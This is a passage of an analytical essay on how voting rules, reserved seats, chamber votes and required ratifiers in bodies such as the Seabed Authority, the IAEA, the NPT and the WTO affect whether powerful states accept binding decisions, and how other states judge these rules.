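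Such a change can have a large effect. If a state has a limit of 1.43 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent and uses only HFC-134a, raising the global warming potential assigned to this gas by 10%, from 1,430 to 1,573, would cut the amount it could use from 1,000 tonnes to about 909. The real effect would depend on whether the parties also recalculated the limit, which they derive from past use of the same gases. A vote on a compute threshold would work in much the same way.

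The treaty also sets a default for when the parties cannot agree. Past use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an earlier substitute for CFCs, counts towards the limits on HFCs, but the amendment's tables list several HCFCs without a value. These count as zero until the parties set a value by adjustment, so any group that can block an adjustment can keep them at zero. The parties appear not to have used this power so far, as the last adjustment on UNEP's list dates from November 2018, two months before the amendment entered into force.

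### Two variants

The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee has its own double-majority rule. The committee has 14 members, seven from the Article 5 parties and seven from the others. The first seven industrial members were Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany. The developing countries chose Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Malaysia, Mexico and Venezuela.

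If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the members voting and a majority of each group. With everyone present, that means ten votes, and four members of either group can block the decision. Contributions give a state no extra votes, so the four could be donors that together pay very little. The United States is the largest contributor, because the shares follow the UN budget scale, but it needs three other donors to stop a project it dislikes.

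The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, gives more weight to money. Before governments reformed it in 1994, donors wanted votes in proportion to contributions, as at the World Bank, while developing countries wanted one vote for each state, as in the UN General Assembly. Under the compromise, if the Facility's council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of members representing 60% of the participating states and 60% of the contributions. Donors that provide more than 40% of the money can therefore block a decision, and so can any group with more than 40% of the states. No single donor has ever given that much, so even the largest needs partners to block a decision, though fewer than it would need if the rule counted donors equally.

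## Reserved seats, chamber votes and required ratifiers

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. In 1994 governments rewrote its rules, largely to satisfy the United States. They reserved a seat for it on the Authority's Council and let small groups of states block the Council's decisions. The United States has still not joined, and its regulators are now processing applications to mine the same seabed under American law.

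### What the United States objected to in 1982

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. A company can mine them only if it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a member state sponsors it. The original text also gave the Authority a mining company, the Enterprise. States had to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and private miners had to sell it their technology on request. The text limited seabed production to protect countries with mines on land.

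In *Statement on United States Participation in the Third United Nations Conference*, Reagan promised in January 1982 to support ratification if the negotiators met his objectives, one of which was that the treaty should not force companies to hand over technology. On 30 April the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. In a July statement, Reagan recalled that he had set six objectives (Reagan Library, 1982). He then refused to sign, and a later statement gives the seabed mining provisions as the reason (Reagan Library, 1983).

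He complained, among other things, that a clause would let three quarters of the parties change the mining rules for everyone, and that the United States would have too weak a role in the 36-member Council. The 1982 text reserved a seat for the largest consumer of the minerals, which at the time was probably the United States, but that seat carried only one vote. A few decisions, such as adopting mining regulations, required consensus. The others required at most a three-quarters majority, so the United States would have needed at least nine other members to block one.

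By the end of the 1980s almost every state that had ratified was a developing country. An Authority without the industrial states would have had little money and few miners to regulate, so in 1990 the UN Secretary-General began informal talks on changing the terms.

### The seat and the four chambers

The result was the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the Convention wherever the two conflict.

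| American objection | What the 1994 Agreement changed |
|---|---|
| Too weak a role in decisions | Reserved a Council seat and introduced chamber voting |
| Amendments could bind the United States without the Senate's consent | Cancelled the review conference that could have adopted them |
| Compulsory sale of technology | Left buyers to the open market, with a general duty to cooperate |
| Limits on production | Removed them |
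| Paying for the Enterprise | Removed the duty to finance it |
| No assured access for future miners | Ended production permits, and kept a rule that favours plans the Authority's experts recommend |

Amendments to the mining rules can still bind every member once three quarters have ratified them, but the Council must first approve them by consensus. Any Council member can therefore block an amendment by formally objecting.

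The Council's 36 seats fall into five groups:

- Group A: four large consumers or importers of the minerals.
- Group B: four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining.
- Group C: four large exporters of the same minerals from mines on land.
- Group D: six developing states with special interests, such as island or landlocked states.
- Group E: eighteen states chosen to balance the regions.

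Group A must include the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, if that state wants a seat. The seat therefore belongs to the United States, although the Agreement never names that country, and China cannot claim the seat by overtaking the American economy. The group must also include the state with the largest economy in Eastern Europe, but the Agreement sets no date for that comparison, so this seat can move from one state to another.

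Groups A, B and C are each a chamber, and the developing states in groups D and E form a fourth. Industrial states in group E belong to no chamber. If the Council cannot reach consensus, a decision of substance needs two thirds of the members voting, and it fails if a majority of any one chamber votes against it. Three members of group A can block a decision that the other 33 support, whereas the two-thirds rule alone would require thirteen votes to block it. The United States would need only two partners to block a decision here, compared with 24 under the Montreal Protocol, because the chambers sort states by their stake in the minerals and three of the chambers are very small.

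Chamber voting only slightly reduces the Council's capacity to act. If the fourth chamber had 18 members and every state voted by coin toss, 3.3% of proposals would pass under the two-thirds rule alone and 2.5% with the chambers added. Giving each of the four members of group A a veto instead would reduce the figure to 0.7%. The chambers also add little to a single group A member's power to prevent action. The share of passing proposals that it could defeat by switching its vote rises only from 37% to 44%. The chambers mainly protect a state that can count on two others in its group.

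The Agreement also gives large contributors power over the Authority's finances. Until the Authority can fund itself, its Finance Committee must include the five largest contributors to the budget. The committee decides matters of substance by consensus, and the Council must base any decision with financial consequences on the committee's recommendations. The United States would almost certainly be one of the five.

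### Recommendations that pass unless the Council rejects them

A company that wants to explore or mine must submit a plan of work. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts that the Council elects, examines the plan and decides by simple majority whether to recommend approval. If it does, the Council must approve the plan unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. If the Commission does not recommend approval, the Council can approve the plan only by the vote required for ordinary decisions of substance.

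Blocking power here works in the applicant's favour. Two members of a four-member chamber can save a plan that the other 34 members of the Council want to reject, because the other two votes in the chamber are not a majority. Group B consists of states that have invested in seabed mining, so its members have reason to protect one another's contractors. The 1982 text favoured applicants even more, since the Council could reject a recommended plan only by consensus. In practice, the 1994 rule moves much of the decision to the Commission, which currently has 41 members.

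In July 2026 the Council considered a request from Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, to extend its exploration contract by five years. Under the 1994 Agreement such an extension "shall be approved" if the contractor has made efforts in good faith but, for reasons beyond its control, could not finish preparing to mine, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. In the International Seabed Authority's *Application for extension of the contract for exploration for polymetallic nodules* (2026), the Commission concluded that the company met this test.

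Critics pointed out that a sister company was seeking American permits to mine in the same areas (Mongabay, *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract*, 2026), but the Council still extended the contract. France, Germany and others wanted it to be clear that the approval did not prejudge a separate inquiry into the contractor's conduct (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*, 2026).

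By contrast, the Council must adopt the rules for commercial mining by consensus, so any of its 36 members can delay them. The July session ended without the rules, and by then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause. As a partial remedy, the 1994 Agreement lets a state whose company plans to mine give the Council two years to finish the rules. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider a pending application and provisionally approve it, relying on the Convention's general terms and any rules it has provisionally adopted. Nauru invoked this clause in 2021, and the two years ended in July 2023 without any rules. The Metals Company turned to the US government before any company had tested the clause.

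### Why the United States is still outside

The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, and President Clinton sent both it and the Convention to the Senate. The country was a provisional member of the Authority until November 1998, when the Agreement's time limit for provisional membership ran out. The Senate's foreign relations committee endorsed the Convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, exactly enough to block the two-thirds majority needed for approval.

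In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American statute. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), NOAA changed its rules in January 2026 to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. The next day, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed, partly overlapping areas where its sister companies hold contracts with the Authority.

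At the Authority's July session, American representatives said their government had so far announced only that it had received applications. By the end of September, NOAA had certified one application for exploration and two conservation groups had sued, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected a decision on its combined application by mid-December. That decision would not yet permit mining. Environmental review would come next, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026).

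The Authority has no jurisdiction over the American leases off American Samoa described in Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026), because they lie in American waters.

Russia, China and the African states objected in July that applications made outside the Authority overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres it has set aside for the Enterprise. *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the American approach "reckless". Members also discussed asking the Convention's seabed tribunal for an opinion on mining by non-parties.

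The concessions of 1994 did not bring the United States into the Law of the Sea treaty. The simplest explanation is that a third of the senators was enough to prevent ratification, even though Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all supported it. Many of those senators objected to an international body controlling access to minerals, and no voting rule could have changed that objection. Groves (2007), in *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, argued that Reagan would have refused even the revised terms. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state from July 1982, disagreed and endorsed the treaty in 2007.

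The United States had alternatives to joining the Convention, which helps explain why opponents lost little by refusing. The Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty*, from the early 1980s, describes the Reagan administration's plan to make reciprocal agreements with other mining states if the talks failed. Nobody mined the deep seabed commercially for the next four decades, so the United States gave up almost no metal by staying out. It also treats most of the Convention's other rules, such as those on navigation, as customary law that binds everyone, and so benefits from them without joining.

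Another explanation, which fits events since 2025 better than the thirty years before, is that the Trump administration wants mining to start soon, while the reserved seat and the chambers mostly help a state block decisions. Even as a member, the United States could not make the Council adopt mining rules.

The Agreement did not bring in the state it was mainly written for, but most other industrial states joined, including Germany, Japan, France and Britain by 1997.

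### Reserved seats at the Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not secretly making weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 members. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, count 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 that the General Conference fills for two-year terms. Every IAEA member has a vote in the General Conference.

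Under the Agency's statute, the outgoing Board designates the 13 each year. It chooses the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including uranium production, then adds the most advanced state from each of the statute's eight world regions not represented among the ten. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are designated every year. A country that builds up a nuclear industry can gain a designated seat without a treaty amendment, whereas a new permanent seat on the Security Council would require one.

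A designated seat carries one vote, like any other seat, and no right to block. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting. If every member votes yes or no at random with equal probability, each has a power to prevent action of about 14%, whether its seat is designated or elected. The budget and the choice of Director General need a two-thirds majority. Twelve votes can block either, so the designated members could do so together, but no single state can.

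In June 2025 the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations on inspections. Russia and China voted against. They can accept losing such a vote partly because the Board cannot impose sanctions itself. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the Agency reports to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions and where both states have a veto. The Board also cannot add to a state's duties by a vote, because inspections rest on agreements that each state has signed.

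Changing the number of seats has been harder than changing which states hold them. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 members. The amendment takes effect only when two thirds of all members accept it, and 25 years later far fewer had done so.

### Amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Membership of the Board also gives a state blocking power over the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

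Article VIII of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a majority of all parties to approve an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every other party that was on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulated. The same states must also ratify the amendment before it takes effect. Around 35 of the roughly 190 parties can therefore each block a change. Most of them hold this power only because they were on the Board at that time, and they have no veto over proposals circulated after they leave the Board. India is on the Board but outside the treaty, so it has no vote on amendments.

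An amendment that meets all these requirements still binds only the parties that ratify it. A nuclear-weapon state could therefore avoid a new duty by not ratifying the amendment, and Article VIII also lets each of these states prevent the other parties from changing the treaty among themselves.

The parties have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that exploded a device before 1967. India first exploded one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, unless the parties moved the cut-off date. That would need the agreement of all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear-weapon states' promise to negotiate disarmament still has no deadline. States that wanted a firmer commitment wrote a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons,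 which 122 of them voted to adopt in 2017, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

The parties took their most important decision outside Article VIII. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In May 1995 they made it permanent without a vote. This was a binding delegated decision that no state could veto. The nuclear-weapon states had little reason to demand a veto, because the majority could choose only how long the existing bargain would last and all five wanted it to be permanent.

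### The 44 ratifiers of the test ban

A required ratifier is a state that must ratify a text before it can take effect for anyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has 44 of them, all named in Annex 2. They are the states that took part in the final negotiations and that the IAEA listed as having nuclear power or research reactors. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of them ratifies.

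The list of required ratifiers addressed a concern of Britain, China and Russia, which did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan stayed free to test. India objected to a clause that made the treaty depend on India's signature, and blocked adoption in the negotiating body, which worked by consensus. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

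By the end of 2025, 35 of the 44 had ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. North Korea, which has tested six nuclear devices, can therefore keep the treaty out of force just as the United States can.

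The length of the list matters as much as the states on it. If each of 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.95^44, or about 10%. If any 40 of the 44 were enough, the chance would be about 93%. In practice, states do not decide independently. Several of those that have not ratified are waiting for one another, which makes a long list even harder to complete because one refusal can lead to others.

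The delay also prevents states from amending the list, because the treaty's amendment procedure applies only once the treaty is in force. The treaty's supporters have built a working worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, but nobody can demand an inspection at the source of a suspicious signal. Most states with nuclear weapons have observed the ban informally. Between the Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998 and the end of 2025, only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device.

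The 1994 seabed Agreement had a less rigid requirement for ratification by key states. It needed 40 ratifiers, including seven from a list of states with an interest in seabed mining, and five of those seven had to be developed countries. No single state could block it, and it entered into force in July 1996 without US ratification. A test ban with this kind of rule would probably be in force today, but perhaps without the United States, Russia and China, the states whose testing it was most meant to stop.

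## Whether voting rules are what makes powerful states accept

Two US decisions do not fit the claim that blocking power brings powerful states into binding agreements. In 1920 the Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations, although the country would have had a permanent seat on the League's Council, which needed unanimity for most decisions. In 1995 the United States joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), where it cannot block a ruling against itself.

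### What the claim predicts

According to the argument that voting rules win powerful states' acceptance, a powerful state can credibly threaten to stay out and wants insurance against decisions it cannot foresee. The other states need its money, markets or troops, so they grant it blocking power. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) uses similar reasoning to explain why some organisations weight their members' votes.

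If voting rules are what makes powerful states accept binding decisions, we would expect these states to stay out of bodies that can bind them against their will, and to ask for more protection the more a body can impose. We would also expect them to leave or obstruct a body when they lose the power to block its decisions, and to comply more reliably with decisions they could have blocked. This last prediction is hard to test because a state that can block decisions rarely faces one it dislikes, so it gives up little by complying.

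### What the comparative data show

Blake and Payton collected the founding voting rules of 266 organisations, about 80% of those that states created between 1944 and 2005. They sorted the rules into unanimity, majority voting with equal votes, and weighted voting. They then estimated how an organisation's features changed the probability of each. The table gives the effect of adding one feature to an organisation of average size that has none of the others.

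| Feature | Rule it makes more likely | Increase in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a bank or fund | Weighted voting | 76 |
| Regulates a commodity, such as oil | Weighted voting | 30 |
| Has a major power among its founders | Weighted voting | 8 |
| Deals with security | Unanimity | 48 |
| Deals with other economic matters | Unanimity | 36 |

Major powers get weighted votes more often, as the argument predicts, but the organisation's area of work matters much more. A bank needs depositors and a commodity body needs the main producers, whether or not they are great powers. In security bodies, the usual protection is unanimity, which gives weak members the same veto as strong ones.

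The chance that an organisation adopts unanimity also falls with the number of founders, from about even with five to almost none with more than 40. Powerful states therefore often join large bodies whose other members can outvote them. But the data set does not record whether those bodies' decisions are binding.

In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) scored 72 organisations, as they stood in 2010, on how far members had given up the power to block decisions. The score covers six kinds of decision and reflects the voting rule, whether states must ratify the result and whether it binds them. An organisation with a single task typically departs from unanimity in three or four of the six, while one that covers 20 policy areas typically does so in only one.

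Organizations with weighted votes or reserved seats had slightly higher scores, but the result was only weakly significant. If protecting powerful states were the main way to get states to accept binding votes, the effect should be stronger. However, the score does not measure whether a particular state can still block a decision. The IMF and the World Bank have the highest scores, yet the United States can block the biggest decisions in both.

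In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) survey the main voting systems and find all of them unsatisfactory. They blame great-power politics less than the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. They propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 unit and 100 votes cost 10,000. A state with a lot at stake could then outvote several states that cared less. But 150 states buying one vote each would still defeat a state that bought 100, so the system would not reassure a government that wants certainty. Posner and Sykes accept that nobody is likely to adopt it soon.

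Archives from the 1940s suggest that a powerful state's view of voting rules can depend on how the rest of the negotiation is going. According to *Designing The Multilateral Trading System* (2016), the American officials who planned an International Trade Organization at first wanted equal votes, because they thought this suited the organization's purposes. They proposed weighted votes like the IMF's after the talks went against them on balance-of-payments rules, which let countries short of foreign currency restrict imports. The final charter kept equal votes, and Congress never approved it.

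### Rival explanations

A simpler explanation is that powerful states accept binding votes when they have already agreed to a purpose and its limits, and the votes settle only details. On this view, a veto would add little. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example. If a party objects to a change in the treaty's list of controlled chemicals, two thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, which then binds every party. No state has a veto. All the parties had already agreed to give up chemical weapons, so the list only settles details of the ban.

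Even so, Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception the treaty does not contain. States also sometimes want blocking power in organisations with a narrow scope. The United States and China are both members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. The European Union has 45% of the votes and no other member has much more than 10%, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, but many issues need unanimity.

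Easy exit may matter as much as the voting rule. WTO members can leave on six months' notice, which limits the risk they take in agreeing to binding rulings. The UN Charter, which has no withdrawal clause, has the strongest vetoes. The IMF does not fit this pattern, because members can leave immediately, yet the United States has kept its blocking minority.

A state may also be able to act outside a body without leaving it. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models a superpower that bargains with other states that have vetoes. Suppose policy ranges from 0, meaning no action, to 10, and the superpower wants 10 while its rival wants 2. The rival will accept anything up to 4, because 4 is as far from its ideal as no action is, so the superpower can get at most 4.

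Now suppose the superpower could act alone and achieve 8, with drawbacks it counts as a loss of 3 points. That would be as bad for it as ending up 5 points short of its ideal. Accepting 4 would leave it 6 short, so its threat to act alone is credible. The rival prefers anything below 8 to unilateral action, so the two can settle between 5 and 8. Voeten finds that such agreements usually fall short of what the superpower wants, and that doubts about its threat can lead to unilateral action that nobody wanted. The model helps explain why a superpower would accept a body in which other states hold vetoes, but not why it would want a veto itself.

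Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* gives a reason why a powerful state might even welcome some constraint. When a neutral body with varied members approves the state's plans, other governments and their publics learn something about its intentions and are more likely to support it. They would learn much less if the state could always get approval.

Payments mostly affect the states that receive them, but a state that pays can gain influence, and weighted votes make that influence formal. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) reports that large economies can steer resources towards partners they prefer where contributions bring votes, but it found no evidence of this in more democratic institutions such as the UN. A rich state may therefore value its votes for helping it achieve its aims as well as for letting it block decisions.

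Trade penalties can bring in states that dislike both a treaty and its voting rule. The United States and the European Community closed the talks that created the WTO by withdrawing from its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and joining the new agreement. Any country that refused the new package would have lost its treaty rights to trade with both. China, which joined in 2001, accepted stricter terms than most earlier members to secure its access to foreign markets, even though it would have no power to block rulings.

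In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that in ordinary times powerful states follow formal rules that give weaker states more say than their power would justify, because otherwise the weaker states would have little reason to take part. In return, the others tolerate informal interference when a powerful state's important interests are at stake. The American threats over the shipping framework resemble this, although the other governments objected to them. For the Soviet Union in 1945, informal influence was a poor substitute for a veto, because it expected to be heavily outnumbered in the UN by states friendly to Washington.

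A last explanation is that vetoes exist because nobody can force a state to obey. Maggi and Morelli, in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model a group of countries that will follow a majority decision only if doing so is in their own interest. Suppose complying would leave an outvoted country 10 worse off, while continued cooperation is worth 3 a year to it, starting next year. If it values each year at 90% of the one before, future cooperation is worth 27 and it complies. At 70%, future cooperation is worth 7 and it defects. In their model, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. This would explain why small states often have vetoes too, which the argument from power cannot explain.

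### Why formal votes are rare

The General Assembly adopts about three quarters of its resolutions without a vote, according to *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010). At the IMF, the chair normally judges the "sense of the meeting" instead of counting votes. The voting rule can still affect the outcome, because the members can work out who would win a vote.

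Suppose a proposal needs 70% of the votes and has 75%. Its opponents know they would lose, so they offer to drop their objection in return for a small change. The supporters may agree, since they need the opponents to carry out the decision. With only 65%, the supporters would have to make larger concessions or give up. Lockwood Payton calls this bargaining "in the shadow of the vote". Blake and Payton give the example of the Inter-American Development Bank, which decides most matters by consensus but has withdrawn loan proposals that lacked the votes to pass.

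Lockwood Payton argues that the group that expects to lose votes will press for consensus. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, developing countries had a large majority and wanted simple majority voting, but the industrial states would not negotiate on that basis. In 1974 the conference agreed not to vote on substance until a two-thirds majority decided that all efforts at consensus had been exhausted. The procedure delayed but did not prevent the vote that the United States lost in 1982.

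She also examined 102 organisations with a formal rule other than unanimity, 18 of which had charters that provided for consensus as well. A major power had helped to found 78% of these 18, against 59% of the rest. The difference is suggestive, but with so few organisations it could be chance. Half of the 18 weight their votes and half do not, so consensus can be a concession to small states in some organisations and a protection for powerful states in others.

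Consensus can also make pressure easier to apply, because a government that changes sides in return for aid only has to stay silent, whereas in a recorded vote it would have to switch publicly. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* calls the result an invisible weighting of votes, in which states use power from outside the rules to get one-sided agreements. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) makes the related point that some WTO members are better able than others to maintain a veto. At the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún, for example, the chair declared a consensus while Bolivia was still objecting, which a chair would be unlikely to do to the United States or China.

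The absence of votes cannot show whether the rule matters, because members would also avoid voting if they thought the rule irrelevant. A change of rule is better evidence. Under GATT, a ruling in a trade dispute took full legal effect only if everyone accepted it, including the loser. Steinberg's *Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* explains that a WTO ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to block it. In 1994 a GATT panel ruled against an American ban on tuna imports, and the ruling never took effect. In 1996, under the new rule, the United States lost a case about its standards for imported gasoline, and it changed them in 1997. The stakes in the two cases differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

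### The cases side by side

The table also includes some cases that the earlier sections don't cover, such as the Single European Act of 1986, which extended majority voting in the European Community.

| Case | What the state could block alone | What else may explain the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted with a veto** | | |
| UN Charter, five great powers, 1945 | Any substantive Council decision | Wartime alliance, need for order |
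| IMF, United States, 1944 | The most important decisions | Main lender, wanted stable trade |
| **Accepted without one** | | |
| Montreal Protocol's new rule, United States, 1990 | Nothing | Narrow scope, exemptions |
| Single European Act, Britain, 1986 | Nothing under majority voting | Wanted to remove others' vetoes |
| WTO rulings, United States, 1995 | Nothing | Wanted rulings against others |
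| Chemical Weapons Convention, United States, 1997 | Nothing | Already destroying its weapons |
| **Refused despite blocking power** | | |
| League of Nations, United States, 1920 | Most Council decisions | Feared a duty to fight |
| Seabed Agreement, United States, from 1994 | Amendments and mining rules; most other decisions with two partners | Senate opposition, little to gain |
| **Refused without it** | | |
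| Baruch Plan, Soviet Union, 1946 | Nothing on punishment | American bombs, inspections |
| Law of the Sea, United States, 1982 | Mining rules, but few other decisions | Technology transfer, production limits |

Britain's acceptance of majority voting in 1986 shows what a powerful state can gain by giving up a veto. Hooghe and Marks describe a study, commissioned by Margaret Thatcher's government, which found that Britain had most to fear from majority voting on social policy and the environment, but that other states' vetoes on market reform were the greater danger. Under the new rule Britain held 10 of the 76 votes and blocking a decision took 23, so it needed at least two partners.

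France had taken the opposite view in 1965. President de Gaulle feared that majority voting would isolate France on the farm policy that supported its farmers, and he brought the Community to a standstill. This fits the prediction that powerful states obstruct when they are about to lose blocking power.

The United States accepted binding WTO rulings partly because it expected to win many cases against others. Any state that ignores a ruling also faces only trade retaliation from the winner. In 2014 the United States paid Brazil $300 million to settle a dispute it had lost over cotton subsidies. It could not block individual rulings it disliked, so from 2017 it used the consensus rule to block appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

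The seabed case can also be used to test whether a voting rule helps the states that do join. Thomas Bräuninger compared the likely outcomes of Council decisions from 1996 to 2002 with and without chamber voting. He found that chamber voting made outcomes more likely to be stable and to have the support of key states. Chamber voting therefore seems able to protect important members.

### The American withdrawals of 2025–26

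If blocking power keeps powerful states in international bodies, we would expect the United States to have left mostly bodies that could outvote it. The Trump administration left the World Health Organization on 22 January 2026 and the Paris Agreement on climate change five days later, and it is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of the year. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies. The table compares some of the bodies the United States has left or is leaving with some it has stayed in.

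| | Left, or ordered withdrawal | Stayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States could block major decisions alone | UN climate convention, Commission for Environmental Cooperation | Security Council, IMF, World Bank |
| United States could not | World Health Organization, UNESCO | International Maritime Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency, Montreal Protocol |

The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus. The council of the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, whose only members are the United States, Canada and Mexico, also decides by consensus. By withdrawing from both, the United States gave up its power to block their decisions. It stayed in the International Maritime Organization, where other members could have outvoted it on the shipping framework.

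What a body works on predicts the withdrawals better than its voting rule does. Many of the 66 bodies work on climate, gender, migration or development, which the administration opposes or does not want to fund. The order to leave the World Health Organization cited its handling of the pandemic, its lack of independence and the size of American payments. Most of the 66 cannot bind their members, so their voting rules would have mattered little. The administration has not left any of the three bodies where the United States can veto sanctions or decisions about large sums of money, but it also has other reasons to stay in those.

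### Necessary, sufficient or neither

The League of Nations and the seabed Agreement show that blocking power is not enough to secure a powerful state's acceptance. In both cases American senators objected to the obligations or to the existence of the body, not to the risk of being outvoted in it.

Blocking power is not always necessary either. Powerful states have accepted binding votes without it where the treaty fixed the purpose in advance, the votes covered technical details or the pace of change, and enforcement against a great power lay outside the voting body. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits this description, since serious violations go to the Security Council, and so does the Montreal Protocol, which allows exemptions and has a limited scope.

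A protective voting rule looks closest to necessary for decisions to impose sanctions or use force, and for bodies whose future duties are open-ended. In none of the cases above did a great power let others impose such a decision on it over its objection. Even the European Union, which has gone furthest in majority voting, normally requires unanimity to adopt sanctions.

The evidence that voting rules make powerful states accept binding decisions is thin. There have been only a handful of great powers and a few dozen important treaties, and one country accounts for most of the cases in the table. The states whose acceptance needs explaining also wrote many of the rules. If the United States had not expected a veto in the IMF, it might have refused to join, or it might have designed a Fund with fewer powers and joined that. Negotiations that failed before producing a text are missing from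 the data sets because they left no organisation behind.

The best test would be an unplanned change in blocking power. The European Union's joint veto over Montreal adjustments is one example, but with no known votes, it is hard to tell whether the Union has behaved differently since gaining it.

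## How states without blocking power judge these rules

In 1992 the Security Council banned flights to and from Libya to make it hand over two men accused of blowing up an American airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity, the forerunner of the African Union, resolved that its members would stop enforcing the ban from September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments accepted a trial in the Netherlands before Scottish judges. Libya handed over the suspects the following April, and the Council suspended its sanctions.

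The Council had three African members when it imposed the ban, and all three abstained. The ban had no end date, so lifting it took a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. African governments could not prevent a veto, but the ban was much less effective without the cooperation of their airports. A state with no blocking power still chooses how fully to comply, and that choice depends partly on whether it sees the body as legitimate. Fear, money and its opinion of the particular decision also affect the choice, so the effect of a voting rule is hard to isolate.

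### Where legitimacy comes from

Scholars of international organisations commonly separate three sources of legitimacy: who takes part in a decision (*input*), how fairly and openly the body reaches it (*throughput*), and what it achieves (*output*). African states faulted the Libyan sanctions on participation, because none of them had a permanent seat, and on fairness, because Libya was offered no neutral court. The sanctions arguably achieved a good result, because the suspects eventually stood trial.

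The sources can conflict. A veto for every state would give everyone a say but leave the body with few results to show.

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, separate procedure, of which the voting rule is only one part, from performance. They ask whether each is democratic, technocratic (competent and efficient) or fair. For example, an IMF loan could come from an undemocratic procedure dominated by rich members, but still rest on good economic advice and have a fair result if it protects the poorest people in the borrowing country.

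Minatti (2024), in *Legitimate governance in international politics*, objects that current theories fix the sources of legitimacy in advance and do not explain why people's expectations change. The Security Council is an example. Its veto has hardly changed since 1945, but many more states now judge it. Only four African states helped to found the UN, when most of the continent was under colonial rule, while 54 of today's 193 members are African.

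### Equal votes or weighted votes

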